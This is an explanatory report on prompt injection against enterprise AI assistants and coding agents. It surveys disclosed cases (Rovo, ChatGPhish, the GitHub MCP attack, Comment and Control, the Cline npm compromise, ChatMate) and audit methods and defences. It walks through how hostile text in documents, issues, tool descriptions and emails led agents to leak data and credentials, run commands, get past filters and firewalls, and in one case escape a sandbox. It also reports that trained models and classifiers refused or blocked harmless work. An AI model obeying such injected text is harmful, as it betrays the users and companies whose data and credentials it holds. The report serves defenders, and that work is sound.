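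Noma and Grafana Labs disagree about how serious this was. Noma said the attack needed no user interaction. Joe McManus, Grafana's head of security, told CyberScoop that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions, even after it warned that they were malicious. He added that there was no evidence of real attacks and that no data had leaked from Grafana's cloud service. According to a summary on daily.dev, Noma answered that the attack took fewer than two steps and that the user saw no warning. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, thought the risk depended heavily on how a customer had set Grafana up, including whether the customer had turned on the AI features and restricted outgoing connections.

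Noma benefits from a dramatic finding and Grafana Labs from a harmless one, and without an independent test it's hard to say who is right. The answer would affect how urgently a customer should have acted, but it matters less for the inventory, because even McManus, in objecting, assumes that the assistant reads instructions in logs.

The list should also include some less obvious sources of hostile text. One is the user's own request, which a link can fill in, as in SearchLeak. Others are stored memories from earlier conversations and outside tools' descriptions of themselves. Tenable, a security company, planted a query in a victim's search history, which Gemini later read to personalise its answers.

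Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) includes a table of eleven attacks on AI assistants. The hostile text entered through a link in four of them, email in three, a document in two, a web form in one and a code repository in one. Varonis chose the cases and found three of the four link attacks itself, so the counts can't show which entry point attackers use most.

### What the assistant can read

The same assistant reads different things for different people, so the second list has to cover accounts as well as products. Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian, works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal pages. When Varonis's researchers asked Rovo what it could read, it listed both, along with Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases and uploaded files. Customers can connect Rovo to more than 50 outside platforms.

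Asking the assistant what it can reach is a quick start, but a model can leave things out or make them up. Administrators' settings and the permissions of real accounts are better evidence. Everything the account can open counts, including folders that nobody had in mind when the company bought the assistant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised there.

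The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attacks on Rovo exposed only the data the signed-in victim could reach, not the whole organisation's. This limits the damage if the victim is a new employee with access to one project, but less so if the victim is a finance director or someone who has collected permissions over ten years and several jobs.

Many sources belong on both of the first two lists. A mailbox contains strangers' text and confidential messages, so an assistant that can search it already has two of the three parts of the trifecta and lacks only a way to send data out.

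### How data can leave

Data may still leave by a route that administrators believe they have closed. On 5 August 2026, the security firm PromptArmor published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, which describes an attack that worked even with web search switched off for the whole organisation. A user uploads a document, perhaps one she found online, and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the document make Rovo append the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to the attacker's web address and then open that address. The attacker reads the contents in his server's log. The user gets suggestions for organising her tickets, and if she returns to the chat later, nothing in it points to the attack.

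Switching off web search made no difference because Rovo still had the tool that opens web addresses. The Hacker News found that Atlassian's page on the setting doesn't say whether it covers addresses the assistant composes itself. The third list should therefore name each tool and what it can do, whatever the settings are called.

The list should also note whether a person or the model chooses each address. PromptArmor traces the flaw to the fact that nothing checks the addresses the agent constructs. An address the model assembles can contain anything in its context, including the text of this morning's tickets, which an address written beforehand could hardly contain. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images from the model's output, which would give data a second way out, but it didn't demonstrate a complete attack that way.

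PromptArmor says it told Atlassian about the flaw on 23 May, received a case number two days later, and heard nothing more despite two reminders. The Hacker News notes that PromptArmor is the only source for the claim that the attack bypasses the web-search setting, and that nobody had confirmed a fix by 8 August. It also questions the label "zero-click", since the victim had to give Rovo the file. PromptArmor did show that nobody had to approve the request that sent the data out.

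Two days after PromptArmor, Varonis published its own attack on Rovo, called RovoBlast. The victim clicked a link that filled Rovo's chat box with the attacker's instructions. Rovo then searched for data with the victim's permissions and sent it out through ResearchAgent, a built-in component that browses websites on its own. Varonis's researcher obtained a private API key (a password that one program uses to access another) from a Confluence page. He also tested the technique on data in SharePoint and Outlook that Rovo could reach through connectors.

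Atlassian fixed this flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid a $6,000 reward. Neither disclosure says whether the fix affected PromptArmor's route through uploaded files, so a customer who hears that Atlassian has fixed "the Rovo flaw" should ask which flaw is meant.

A web-browsing tool is an obvious way for data to leave, but Varonis stresses that data can also escape from an assistant with no direct internet access. In SearchLeak, it left through the victim's browser and Bing, and in one of the ReLeak attacks, it left through Microsoft's processing of a new file. Gemini had stopped displaying images and links in the way that once made theft simple, but Tenable's researchers found another exit in its browsing tool.

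Data can also leave without a web request. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarises an attack on Atlassian's MCP server that began with a support ticket from an outsider. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, hidden instructions made the tool copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. Data can leak the same way through any record that a customer or supplier can see, and a filter on outgoing web traffic won't catch it.

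Elsewhere, Willison recommends removing the exit because it is generally the easiest of the three parts to remove, but he also writes that the ways a tool can send data out are "almost limitless". Closing every exit is feasible for a tool that can only answer in plain text, but much harder for one that browses, creates files, sends mail and updates tickets. For an assistant like that, it may be easier to take away some of the private data or some of the strangers' text.

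An assistant's answer can also do harm by directing the reader to an attacker's site. In ChatGPhish, an attack that the security company Permiso published on 29 May 2026, the attacker adds instructions to a web page that a visitor then asks ChatGPT to summarise. The answers Permiso shows contain a genuine summary followed by a fake notice that someone has added a new device to the user's account. The notice links to the attacker's site and looks like part of ChatGPT's own answer.

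In one version, the notice contained a QR code instead of a link. Scanning it with a phone bypasses the browser warnings and blocked-site lists on the victim's work computer. In another, the answer loaded an image from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address, browser type and when she received the summary. The attack needed no access to company files.

OpenAI first marked Permiso's report as not reproducible. After Permiso sent more detail, OpenAI marked it as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's timeline does not list a fix.

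### Damage without theft

ChatGPhish doesn't fit the trifecta well, since the victim gives up her password herself and the assistant needs no private data. The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an assistant that passes it can still be dangerous. The instructions in Cato's support ticket could alter internal records as well as copy them. If hostile text makes the procurement assistant order 10,000 brackets instead of 1,000, the company loses money even though no data is stolen.

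Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October and partly inspired by the trifecta, covers more of these cases. It gives three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means to make a lasting change, such as placing an order or deleting a file. Meta says that until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, meaning a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

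Meta applies this to an agent that manages an inbox. The agent could read only mail from trusted senders, so that hostile text never arrives. It could run in a test environment without real data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through. For example, it can search the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

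Meta claims only that the Rule of Two avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too generous.

Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and creates purchase orders but can't read any contracts. Meta's wording of [B] includes sensitive systems as well as confidential data, so if the ordering system counts as sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A company that considers only confidential data would count two properties and let the agent run unsupervised, and a hostile email could then trigger an order. It therefore seems wise to treat any system in which a false entry costs money as sensitive.

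An agent with only [A] and [B] can't send or change anything, but it can still give a false answer. Meta puts misinformation among the lower-consequence results that the rule doesn't cover, but for a company the consequences may not be low. In Måløy's test, Copilot halved every financial figure in a report, and a manager who trusted such a report could make an expensive decision. Human approval is a weak safeguard here because the approver may be relying on the same false summary. Meta also concedes that users sometimes confirm a warning blindly.

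Restricting an agent to trusted senders can also fail, because an attacker who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox can write from it. ChatGPhish can work even against an assistant that satisfies the rule, because summarising public web pages doesn't require [B]. The inventory should therefore also record which decisions people make based on the assistant's answers.

### The inventory for the procurement assistant

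The table below lists what the procurement assistant reads and what it can do. A dash means that the part only produces output.

| Part of the assistant | Who can put text there | Private data within reach | What it can send out or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's request | The buyer; an outsider, if she pastes his text or opens a link that fills in the request | Only what she types | Nothing |
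| Supplier emails | Anyone who knows her address | Quotes, negotiations and anything else in the mailbox | Nothing |
| Contract archive | Purchasing staff; suppliers, who drafted parts of the contracts | Every contract she may read | Nothing |
| Sending replies | — | — | Data to any address; promises in her name |
| Creating purchase orders | — | — | Orders in the company's name; data, if suppliers can read the notes on an order |
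| Answer in the chat window | — | — | Data, if the window loads outside images or shows outside links; false information to the buyer |

The archive can let in hostile text even though only employees can add to it. A supplier's lawyer may have written half of a contract, and a sentence addressed to an assistant could sit in an appendix for years. The purchase order can carry data out. It looks like an internal record, but it goes to the supplier, along with whatever the assistant writes in the order's notes.

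An attacker can combine any entry with any store of private data and any exit. With three entries, two stores (the mailbox and the archive) and three exits, there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible routes for theft. If the company closes one exit by blocking outside images and links in the chat window, 12 routes remain. The routes aren't equally practical, so the number doesn't measure risk, but it shows how little a company gains from closing only one exit.

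The next table shows which combinations of access make theft possible. In each row, the assistant has only the access listed, and its answers in the chat window are plain text unless noted.

| What the assistant can use | Can an outsider steal data? | What else he could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox, archive, replies to any address | **Yes** | Make promises in the buyer's name |
| Mailbox, replies to any address | **Yes**, from the mailbox | Make promises in the buyer's name |
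| Archive, replies to any address | **Yes**, if he got hostile text into a contract | Make promises in the buyer's name |
| Mailbox, archive, chat answers that load outside images | **Yes**, without a click | Give the buyer false information or a phishing link |
| Mailbox, archive, purchase orders with notes that suppliers can read | **Yes** | Change a quantity or price |
| Mailbox, archive, replies that the buyer must approve | Only if she approves a draft that contains the data | Mislead her about what she is approving |
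| One email that the buyer selects, purchase orders | Hardly; the context contains little that he doesn't know | Place or change an order |
| Mailbox, archive | No, unless the buyer passes the data on herself | Give her a false comparison of prices |

Removing the assistant's access to the archive doesn't prevent theft, because the mailbox is private too. Letting the assistant write only to approved suppliers, which is one of Meta's suggestions for the inbox agent, wouldn't help much either, because the attacker in this example is an approved supplier and receives the stolen prices in the reply he was expecting. Limiting what the assistant can read while it answers him would help more. If it could open only his own emails and contracts during that task, most of what he could steal would be documents he already has.

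## Finding which tools and credentials an attacker could reach

Two assistants with the same tools can expose a company to very different losses, because each tool uses a credential and some credentials grant far more access than others. An attacker who controls an assistant through hostile text can exploit its credentials in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

An attacker can have the assistant use a credential that he never sees. This is called the confused deputy problem. For example, a supplier's email could make the procurement assistant fetch a competing supplier's contract with the buyer's access token. To address this, the company has to reduce what the token permits or control what the assistant does with it. Guarding the token more closely or replacing it every hour doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant will still present whichever token is current.

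An attacker can have the assistant find a secret and send it to him, such as a password in an old email, an API key on an internal page (as in RovoBlast) or the value of an environment variable. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them for keys. The attacker can then use the secret from his own computer, so the company has to revoke it, not just switch off the assistant. Before an attack, the company can keep secrets out of everything the assistant reads and make them expire quickly.

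If the assistant can run programs, an attacker may also be able to run his own code. That code can go beyond the tools the developers defined, searching files for more credentials or altering files that other programs will use later. Revoking the assistant's token doesn't undo those changes, so after an attack the company has to rebuild whatever the code could have changed. The company also needs to run the assistant's programs on an isolated machine that holds no secrets and shares nothing with important systems.

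### How MCP connects tools, and where hostile text enters

With MCP, a program called an MCP server sits between the assistant and a service such as a mail system. When the assistant's application connects, the server sends it a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the arguments. The application puts this list in the model's context. When the model produces a tool call, the application passes it to the server. The server carries out the call using a service credential that the model doesn't need to see, then returns the result.

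Hostile text can arrive in a tool's result, for example when the tool returns a supplier's email or another agent's output. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which summarises a Cisco report, gives the example of a compromised research agent that hides instructions in its output. A financial agent reads the output and makes unintended trades.

Attackers can also put hostile text in a tool's description, which is known as tool poisoning. For example, the description of a currency converter might contain an instruction to include the text of the latest contract with every request. Employees rarely read these descriptions, but the model receives them before it opens any email. Because OpenAI's format puts tool definitions among the developer's instructions, the model may be more likely to follow an instruction hidden there than the same instruction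 in an email.

The server that provides a tool may belong to an attacker. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), an agent can't tell a malicious server from a legitimate one, and hidden instructions in the server's tool descriptions can make the agent leak data. Whoever runs the server also receives every argument the model sends to it and controls what the server returns. An attacker can show harmless descriptions while the company reviews the server and change them later, so the company should check after approval that the descriptions haven't changed.

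Chu classified 116 research papers published between January 2021 and April 2026. None of them offered a defence against attacks that build up over several sessions and target the wider ecosystem of agents, the category that includes MCP. Chu classified the papers alone and mostly left out vendors' advisories and conference talks, so companies may already use defences that the survey missed.

The add-ons to check include skills as well as MCP servers. *APEX* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence for agents, also covers skills, which are packages of written instructions with small helper programs. An agent reads a skill in order to follow it, so it is more likely to obey a hostile sentence there.

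### The GitHub case and the fake email package

In 2025, an attack through GitHub's MCP server showed that an assistant can misuse a credential without revealing it. A repository holds a project's code and can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an issue. Help Net Security reports that hidden instructions in a malicious issue hijacked an agent and caused it to leak data from private repositories.

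The attack needed only one token that covered both public and private repositories. When the owner asked the agent to look through the issues in the public repository, the server returned the attacker's text along with the genuine reports. The agent followed the instructions in that text, read the private repositories, and put what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. Each request to GitHub carried a valid token from a user who was entitled to make that request.

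A token valid only for the public repository would have stopped the agent from reading any private ones. Replacing the token afterwards would not have helped, because the attacker never had it. Checking where the server's software came from would not have helped either, because the software was GitHub's own and carried out the agent's requests.

That check would have helped in another case in Cisco's report. Someone published a fake package on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, that imitated a tool for connecting to email. An assistant using it would send each message correctly, but the package's own code would then silently send a copy to an attacker's address.

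This was malicious software that needed no prompt injection. A filter for hostile text would have found nothing, and a model immune to injection would have leaked the same messages. To prevent the leak, the company would have had to check who published the package and what its code did, and check each later version before installing it. People describe both cases as MCP attacks, which hides the fact that the remedy for one is useless against the other. Tool poisoning falls between the two, because a dishonest publisher supplies the tool but still needs the model to follow the instructions in its text.

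### Coding agents in automated build systems

Software teams use automated build systems, such as GitHub Actions, to test and publish their code. A GitHub Actions workflow is a script that starts when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue or proposing a change to the code (a pull request). It runs on a temporary machine and often has access to secrets, including the tokens for publishing new releases. Some teams have added AI agents to these workflows to sort issues or review changes. An outsider's text then reaches an agent on a machine that holds the project's credentials, without any employee having to open anything.

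In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack on three such agents. He worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attack stole credentials belonging to the repository that ran the agent, according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The table summarises SecurityWeek's account, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

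| Agent | Where the hostile text was | What the agent did | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Ran commands and revealed credentials in a security finding or the workflow's log | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue and comments on it | Revealed a complete API key | Added warnings to the model's instructions and paid $1,337 |
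| Copilot agent (GitHub) | A hidden comment in an issue, which someone had to assign to Copilot | Got past the filter on environment variables and the network firewall while searching for secrets | Called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |

In all three cases, the credentials left through GitHub. The agents needed to contact GitHub to do their work, so blocking connections to unknown servers wouldn't have stopped the theft.

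Guan blames the common design, in which the agent has powerful tools and secrets in the same place where it reads strangers' text. He told SecurityWeek that neither Google's nor Anthropic's fix changes this. Google's agent has the same tools as before. Anthropic blocked "ps", a command that lists running programs, but didn't reduce the agent's tools to those a security review needs. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different wording, but he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. His criticism of the design still looks sound, since an agent can review code without being able to run arbitrary commands. None of the vendors published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, so a team using one of these agents could easily have missed the problem.

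How exposed a project is depends on its settings. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that start when an outsider opens a pull request from their own copy of the code. It doesn't withhold them from workflows that start when someone opens an issue, and teams can also choose settings that give outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. A reviewer therefore has to read the workflow file, because she can learn little from the agent's name alone.

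### How attackers got Cline's release credentials

On 17 February 2026, an unauthorised person published a new version of Cline's command-line program on npm. Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently passed five million installations. The only change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company's own account, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public security advisory, both describe this change. Cline replaced the package after about eight hours. By then people had downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

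Cline introduced the weakness on 21 December 2025, when it added an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title straight into the model's prompt, and the agent could run any command that a person could type in a shell on its machine.

Security researcher Adnan Khan, who wrote *Clinejection*, discovered the problem and tested it on a copy of the repository. He wrote a title that looked like a routine technical notice but contained an instruction to install a package. The agent complied in every test. The package ran a script as soon as the installation began, so the model had no chance to inspect the script first.

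The agent's GitHub token could only read the code and write to issues, and the only secret directly within reach was the model's API key. But GitHub lets workflows on a project's main branch share a cache of files, so that they don't have to download the same components every time. Code in the issue-sorting workflow could replace the genuine files in the cache with altered ones. The workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code on a machine that held the publishing tokens.

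Cline's tokens for publishing test versions could also publish the version that everybody used. The two marketplaces for its editor extension tie each token to a publisher rather than to a single product. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline released its test and normal versions under the same package name.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, tried several more times to reach the company, and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Npm's management page then showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything, but the npm token still worked six days later.

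Rizwan confirms that the injection flaw existed and that someone used a compromised token, but he describes the route from one to the other only as a possible attack. The best evidence that someone took this route is in Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Using an AI security tool, he searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first I, had opened the issue on 28 January. Its title contained an injection copied from Khan's test repository, which had been public. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error".

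Khan has told Bargury that the account isn't his, and the AI Incident Database includes Khan's statement that he tested only on a copy. He also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind a badly altered cache would cause.

Together, these traces make it very likely that prompt injection let the attacker in, but they don't prove it. None of the three accounts includes a log of the npm token being stolen, and the person who published the altered package may not be the one who stole the token. The issue title could start the attack, but the attacker also needed a weakness in the build system to get from the agent to the tokens, and the npm token remained usable until 17 February because an attempt to revoke it failed. The headline about an issue title compromising 4,000 machines leaves out these steps.

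Bargury thinks the attacker was hunting for bugs and wanted to demonstrate one, which would fit the harmless change to the package. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, using a branch name (a label for a line of development) that a script ran as a command. That attack involved no language model. Text from outsiders was a danger in build systems before anyone added agents, but an agent with a shell gives attackers another way to get such text run as commands. Rizwan calls Cline's arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

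Cline has since removed the agent, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and begun publishing on npm without long-lived tokens. A token stolen in late January would have been useless on 17 February if it had expired within an hour. But the attacker's code could still have published a release while the nightly workflow was running and the token was valid, so Cline also needed to stop hostile code from reaching that workflow.

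### ChatMate: a document that opened a two-way channel

Office assistants can run code too. The data-security company Rubrik used Microsoft 365 Copilot's code interpreter in its ChatMate attack. Rubrik's research group, Rubrik Zero Labs, links the attack to the flaw CVE-2026-32193.

*Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes an attack in which an employee uploads a Word document for an ordinary task, and white text on the document's white background causes Copilot to run the attacker's code. The code then escapes from its sandbox through a flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure and reaches a server with internet access. From there it opens a two-way channel to the attacker, who can send prompts into the employee's live Copilot session and read the answers.

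At a press briefing in Tokyo, Rubrik showed a recording in which the attacker asked for every document containing passwords and for summaries of private meetings. The victim's screen showed only a harmless answer about the document she had uploaded, according to HeadTopics.

With ChatMate, the attacker could read each answer before deciding what to ask next, whereas in EchoLeak he had to write all his instructions before he knew what Copilot would find. The ChatMate attack combined all three ways of exploiting credentials. The attacker's code opened the channel, Copilot searched with the victim's permissions without giving him her token, and he could keep any password that appeared in the answers. Repairing the sandbox closes the channel, but the passwords will work until somebody changes them.

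Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026 and received $48,000 from Microsoft, which fixed it in April without customers having to do anything. Rubrik presented the attack in August at the Black Hat security conference, where SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) covered it. The attack needed several separate weaknesses, including one outside Copilot, so it seems harder than Fiehler, writing for Rubrik, suggests when he calls such an attack "relatively easy to do". His claim that the victim would have had little chance of noticing is more plausible.

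### Tracing each tool to its credentials

A company can look for such chains in its own assistant before an attacker does. *APEX* offers a starting point, because its defence requires a record of every tool, MCP server and skill before the agent begins work. For each unit *u*, the record is

M(u) = (Σ_in, Σ_out, χ_obs, χ_eff, S)

Σ_in and Σ_out are the unit's input and output formats. χ_obs indicates whether the unit returns anything the agent can see, and χ_eff indicates whether it affects anything outside. S lists the places where the agent reads text from the unit, such as a tool's results or a skill's instructions.

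This record doesn't include credentials, so the company has to add them:

1. List the tools from the configuration that the assistant really loads, including every tool an MCP server adds, and read their descriptions.
2. For each tool, find the credential it uses, whose identity it carries and where it is stored.
3. Look up what the credential permits in the service itself. The tool's name is a poor guide, as Cline's "nightly" tokens showed.
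4. Note when the credential expires and who can revoke it. After revoking one, try to use it. Cline now tests the credential itself and no longer relies on a management page.
5. Search whatever the tool can read for other secrets, including old messages, files, logs and environment variables.
6. If the tool runs code, list what else is on that machine and which other systems use the same files, cache or network.
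7. Treat every secret found in steps 5 and 6 as a new credential, and go back to step 3.

The last step makes this a search that continues until it finds nothing new. If K₀ is the set of credentials the assistant starts with, and s(K) is the set of further credentials that someone holding K could reach, then

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ ∪ s(Kₙ)

and the search ends when Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ. For Cline's agent, K₀ contained a weak GitHub token and the key for the model. One round through the shared cache added the publishing tokens for npm and both extension marketplaces. A reviewer who stopped at K₀ would have called the agent low-risk.

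Suppose the procurement assistant reads mail and contracts with tokens that act for the buyer. The ordering system is older and has a single account for the whole department. The API key for that account is stored in an environment variable on the server that runs the ordering tool. To save money, the company recently added another tool to the same server, which runs short programs to compare suppliers' price lists.

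| Tool | Credential | What the credential permits | Lifetime | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Token acting for the buyer | Reading her whole mailbox | One hour, renewed automatically | Passwords, login codes and password-reset links in emails |
| Search contracts | Token acting for the buyer | Reading every contract she may open | One hour, renewed automatically | Bank details and portal passwords in appendices |
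| Send replies | Token acting for the buyer | Writing to anyone from her address | One hour, renewed automatically | None, but it can carry secrets out |
| Create purchase orders | The department's API key | Creating, changing and cancelling any buyer's orders | Until someone revokes it | None through its normal results |
| Compare price lists | None of its own | Whatever the server's operating system allows | Not applicable | The department's API key |

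Access to the mailbox can also give an attacker access to other accounts, because many websites send password reset links by email. An attacker could request a reset for the buyer's account at a supplier's portal and have the assistant forward the link. Every account whose password can be reset through her mailbox therefore belongs in the next round of the search.

An attacker could get the department's API key through the comparison tool, even though it looks the safest in the table because it has no credential and only does arithmetic. A supplier could send a price list with hostile text that makes the assistant run a program to read the server's environment variables. The key would then be in the assistant's context, and the assistant could include it in the reply. If the ordering system accepts connections from outside the company, the supplier could change any buyer's orders from his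 own computer until someone revoked the key. Revoking it would also stop the whole department from ordering until it had a new one.

Moving the comparison tool to a separate machine with no keys would close that path. But a hostile email could still make the assistant place an order through the ordering tool, which is meant to use the same key. To prevent that, the company has to restrict the orders the assistant can place.

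## Choosing defences in the model and in front of it

Restricting credentials limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked assistant, but it doesn't make the assistant harder to hijack. Developers make hijacking harder by training the model to ignore instructions from low-ranking sources, marking untrusted text so the model can recognise it, and screening text with a separate program before the model reads it. A company that buys a finished assistant has to accept the model's training, but one that builds or configures its own assistant can usually add marking and screening.

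### Training the model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI could train a model to prioritise developer instructions over user instructions, and both over instructions in tool results. It calls a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the higher-ranking ones, and misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. For a chatbot that sells cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, while her order to sell her a car for a dollar is misaligned. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse to continue if it can't ignore them.

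The researchers used language models to produce the training examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank. They then trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. To cover indirect injection, they had another model plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for misleading the target model. The target then learned to answer as it would have without the planted text.

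This method treats every instruction in a search result as misaligned, which is too strict for office work such as confirming a delivery date when a supplier asks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would resist injection but be much less useful. Their trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, a problem they expected more training data to fix. But its defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63 percent, and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30 percent, although the training had left out jailbreaks.

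A later paper, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), refines the ranking by using five levels and penalising the model more for serious violations, such as letting a tool result override the platform's safety rules. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input, making the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

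SecAlign, another training method, also uses pairs of answers, a better one that does the user's task and a worse one that follows an injected instruction. Meta SecAlign is Meta's Llama 3.3 model trained this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary Llama on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some of the text it reads contains injections. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 35 percent of cases against ordinary Llama and 5 percent against Meta SecAlign. Meta SecAlign also completed more of the users' tasks (73 percent against 57 percent), so in this test the added resistance didn't make the model less useful.

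Training of this kind depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect privileged text gives that text more influence, even if an attacker forged the label. The paper cites an attack called ChatInject, which puts imitation role markers inside a tool's output. Software that builds the context should therefore remove or disable anything in retrieved text that looks like a role marker. That won't stop an attacker who imitates only the wording of a privileged message, which Ye and colleagues found can be enough.

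### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of spotlighting, Microsoft's method for marking untrusted text. In each, software alters the untrusted text before adding it to the context. The developer's instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything in that text.

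- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so a supplier's sentence might become "Please^confirm^the^delivery^date".
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in another notation, such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode the text as it works.

The researchers tested these on 1,000 documents containing instructions for the model to forget its previous instructions and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, 50 to 60 percent of the attacks succeeded. A plain warning in the developer's instructions hardly helped. Delimiting cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to about 3 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, 8 percent of attacks succeeded against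 datamarking and 1.8 percent against encoding.

Delimiting is easy to add, but an attacker who learns the closing marker can type it and make the text that follows appear to be outside the document. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiting. For datamarking, they suggest a character that Unicode, the character standard, reserves for private use, because software can safely delete it from incoming text. Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests, though it may not suit program code. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, while GPT-4 could mostly still do them. Base64 encoding also makes text a third longer.

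Google tried its own version of marking in Gemini, inserting a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that this worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack, which made the model less likely to read them as an instruction. Microsoft had explained that marking works by showing the model where text came from. If Google's finding holds generally, marking separates sources less reliably than Microsoft hoped, and an attacker can look for wording that still works when broken up. Google expected its version to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

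An instruction to print a keyword is also easier for a model to resist than a paragraph that resembles a supplier's ordinary request, so Microsoft's low rates probably make the method look more effective than it is.

### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier estimates the probability that a text contains an injection. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, software can delete the text, stop the task or alert someone. Many classifiers are small language models trained on a mix of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Developers can also ask a large model whether the text contains an injection. A simpler filter measures perplexity, meaning how improbable the text is according to a language model, and flags the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

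Screening is popular because a company can add it without changing the main model. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a classifier called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists classifiers among several layers of protection in Gemini. The classifier must run on tool results as well as on what employees type, or it will never scan the supplier's email. It also needs regular updates, and Google runs internal and external programmes to find and catalogue new attacks on its office products.

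Screening adds some delay and computing cost, but its main drawback is usually that it blocks legitimate work. On AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of users' tasks with no classifier and only 39 percent with either of two popular ones. Raising the classifier's threshold blocks less legitimate work but lets more attacks through. This trade-off is hard to avoid because a classifier usually judges a text without knowing what the user asked for. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier with an email whose instructions seemed meant for its human recipient.

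### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants read 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are hostile, and a filter catches 95 percent of the hostile messages but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Each day it would flag about 500 harmless messages and 9 or 10 hostile ones. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

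On an average day, the filter catches 9.5 hostile messages and flags 0.005 × 99,990, or about 500, harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

9.5 / (9.5 + 499.95) ≈ 0.019

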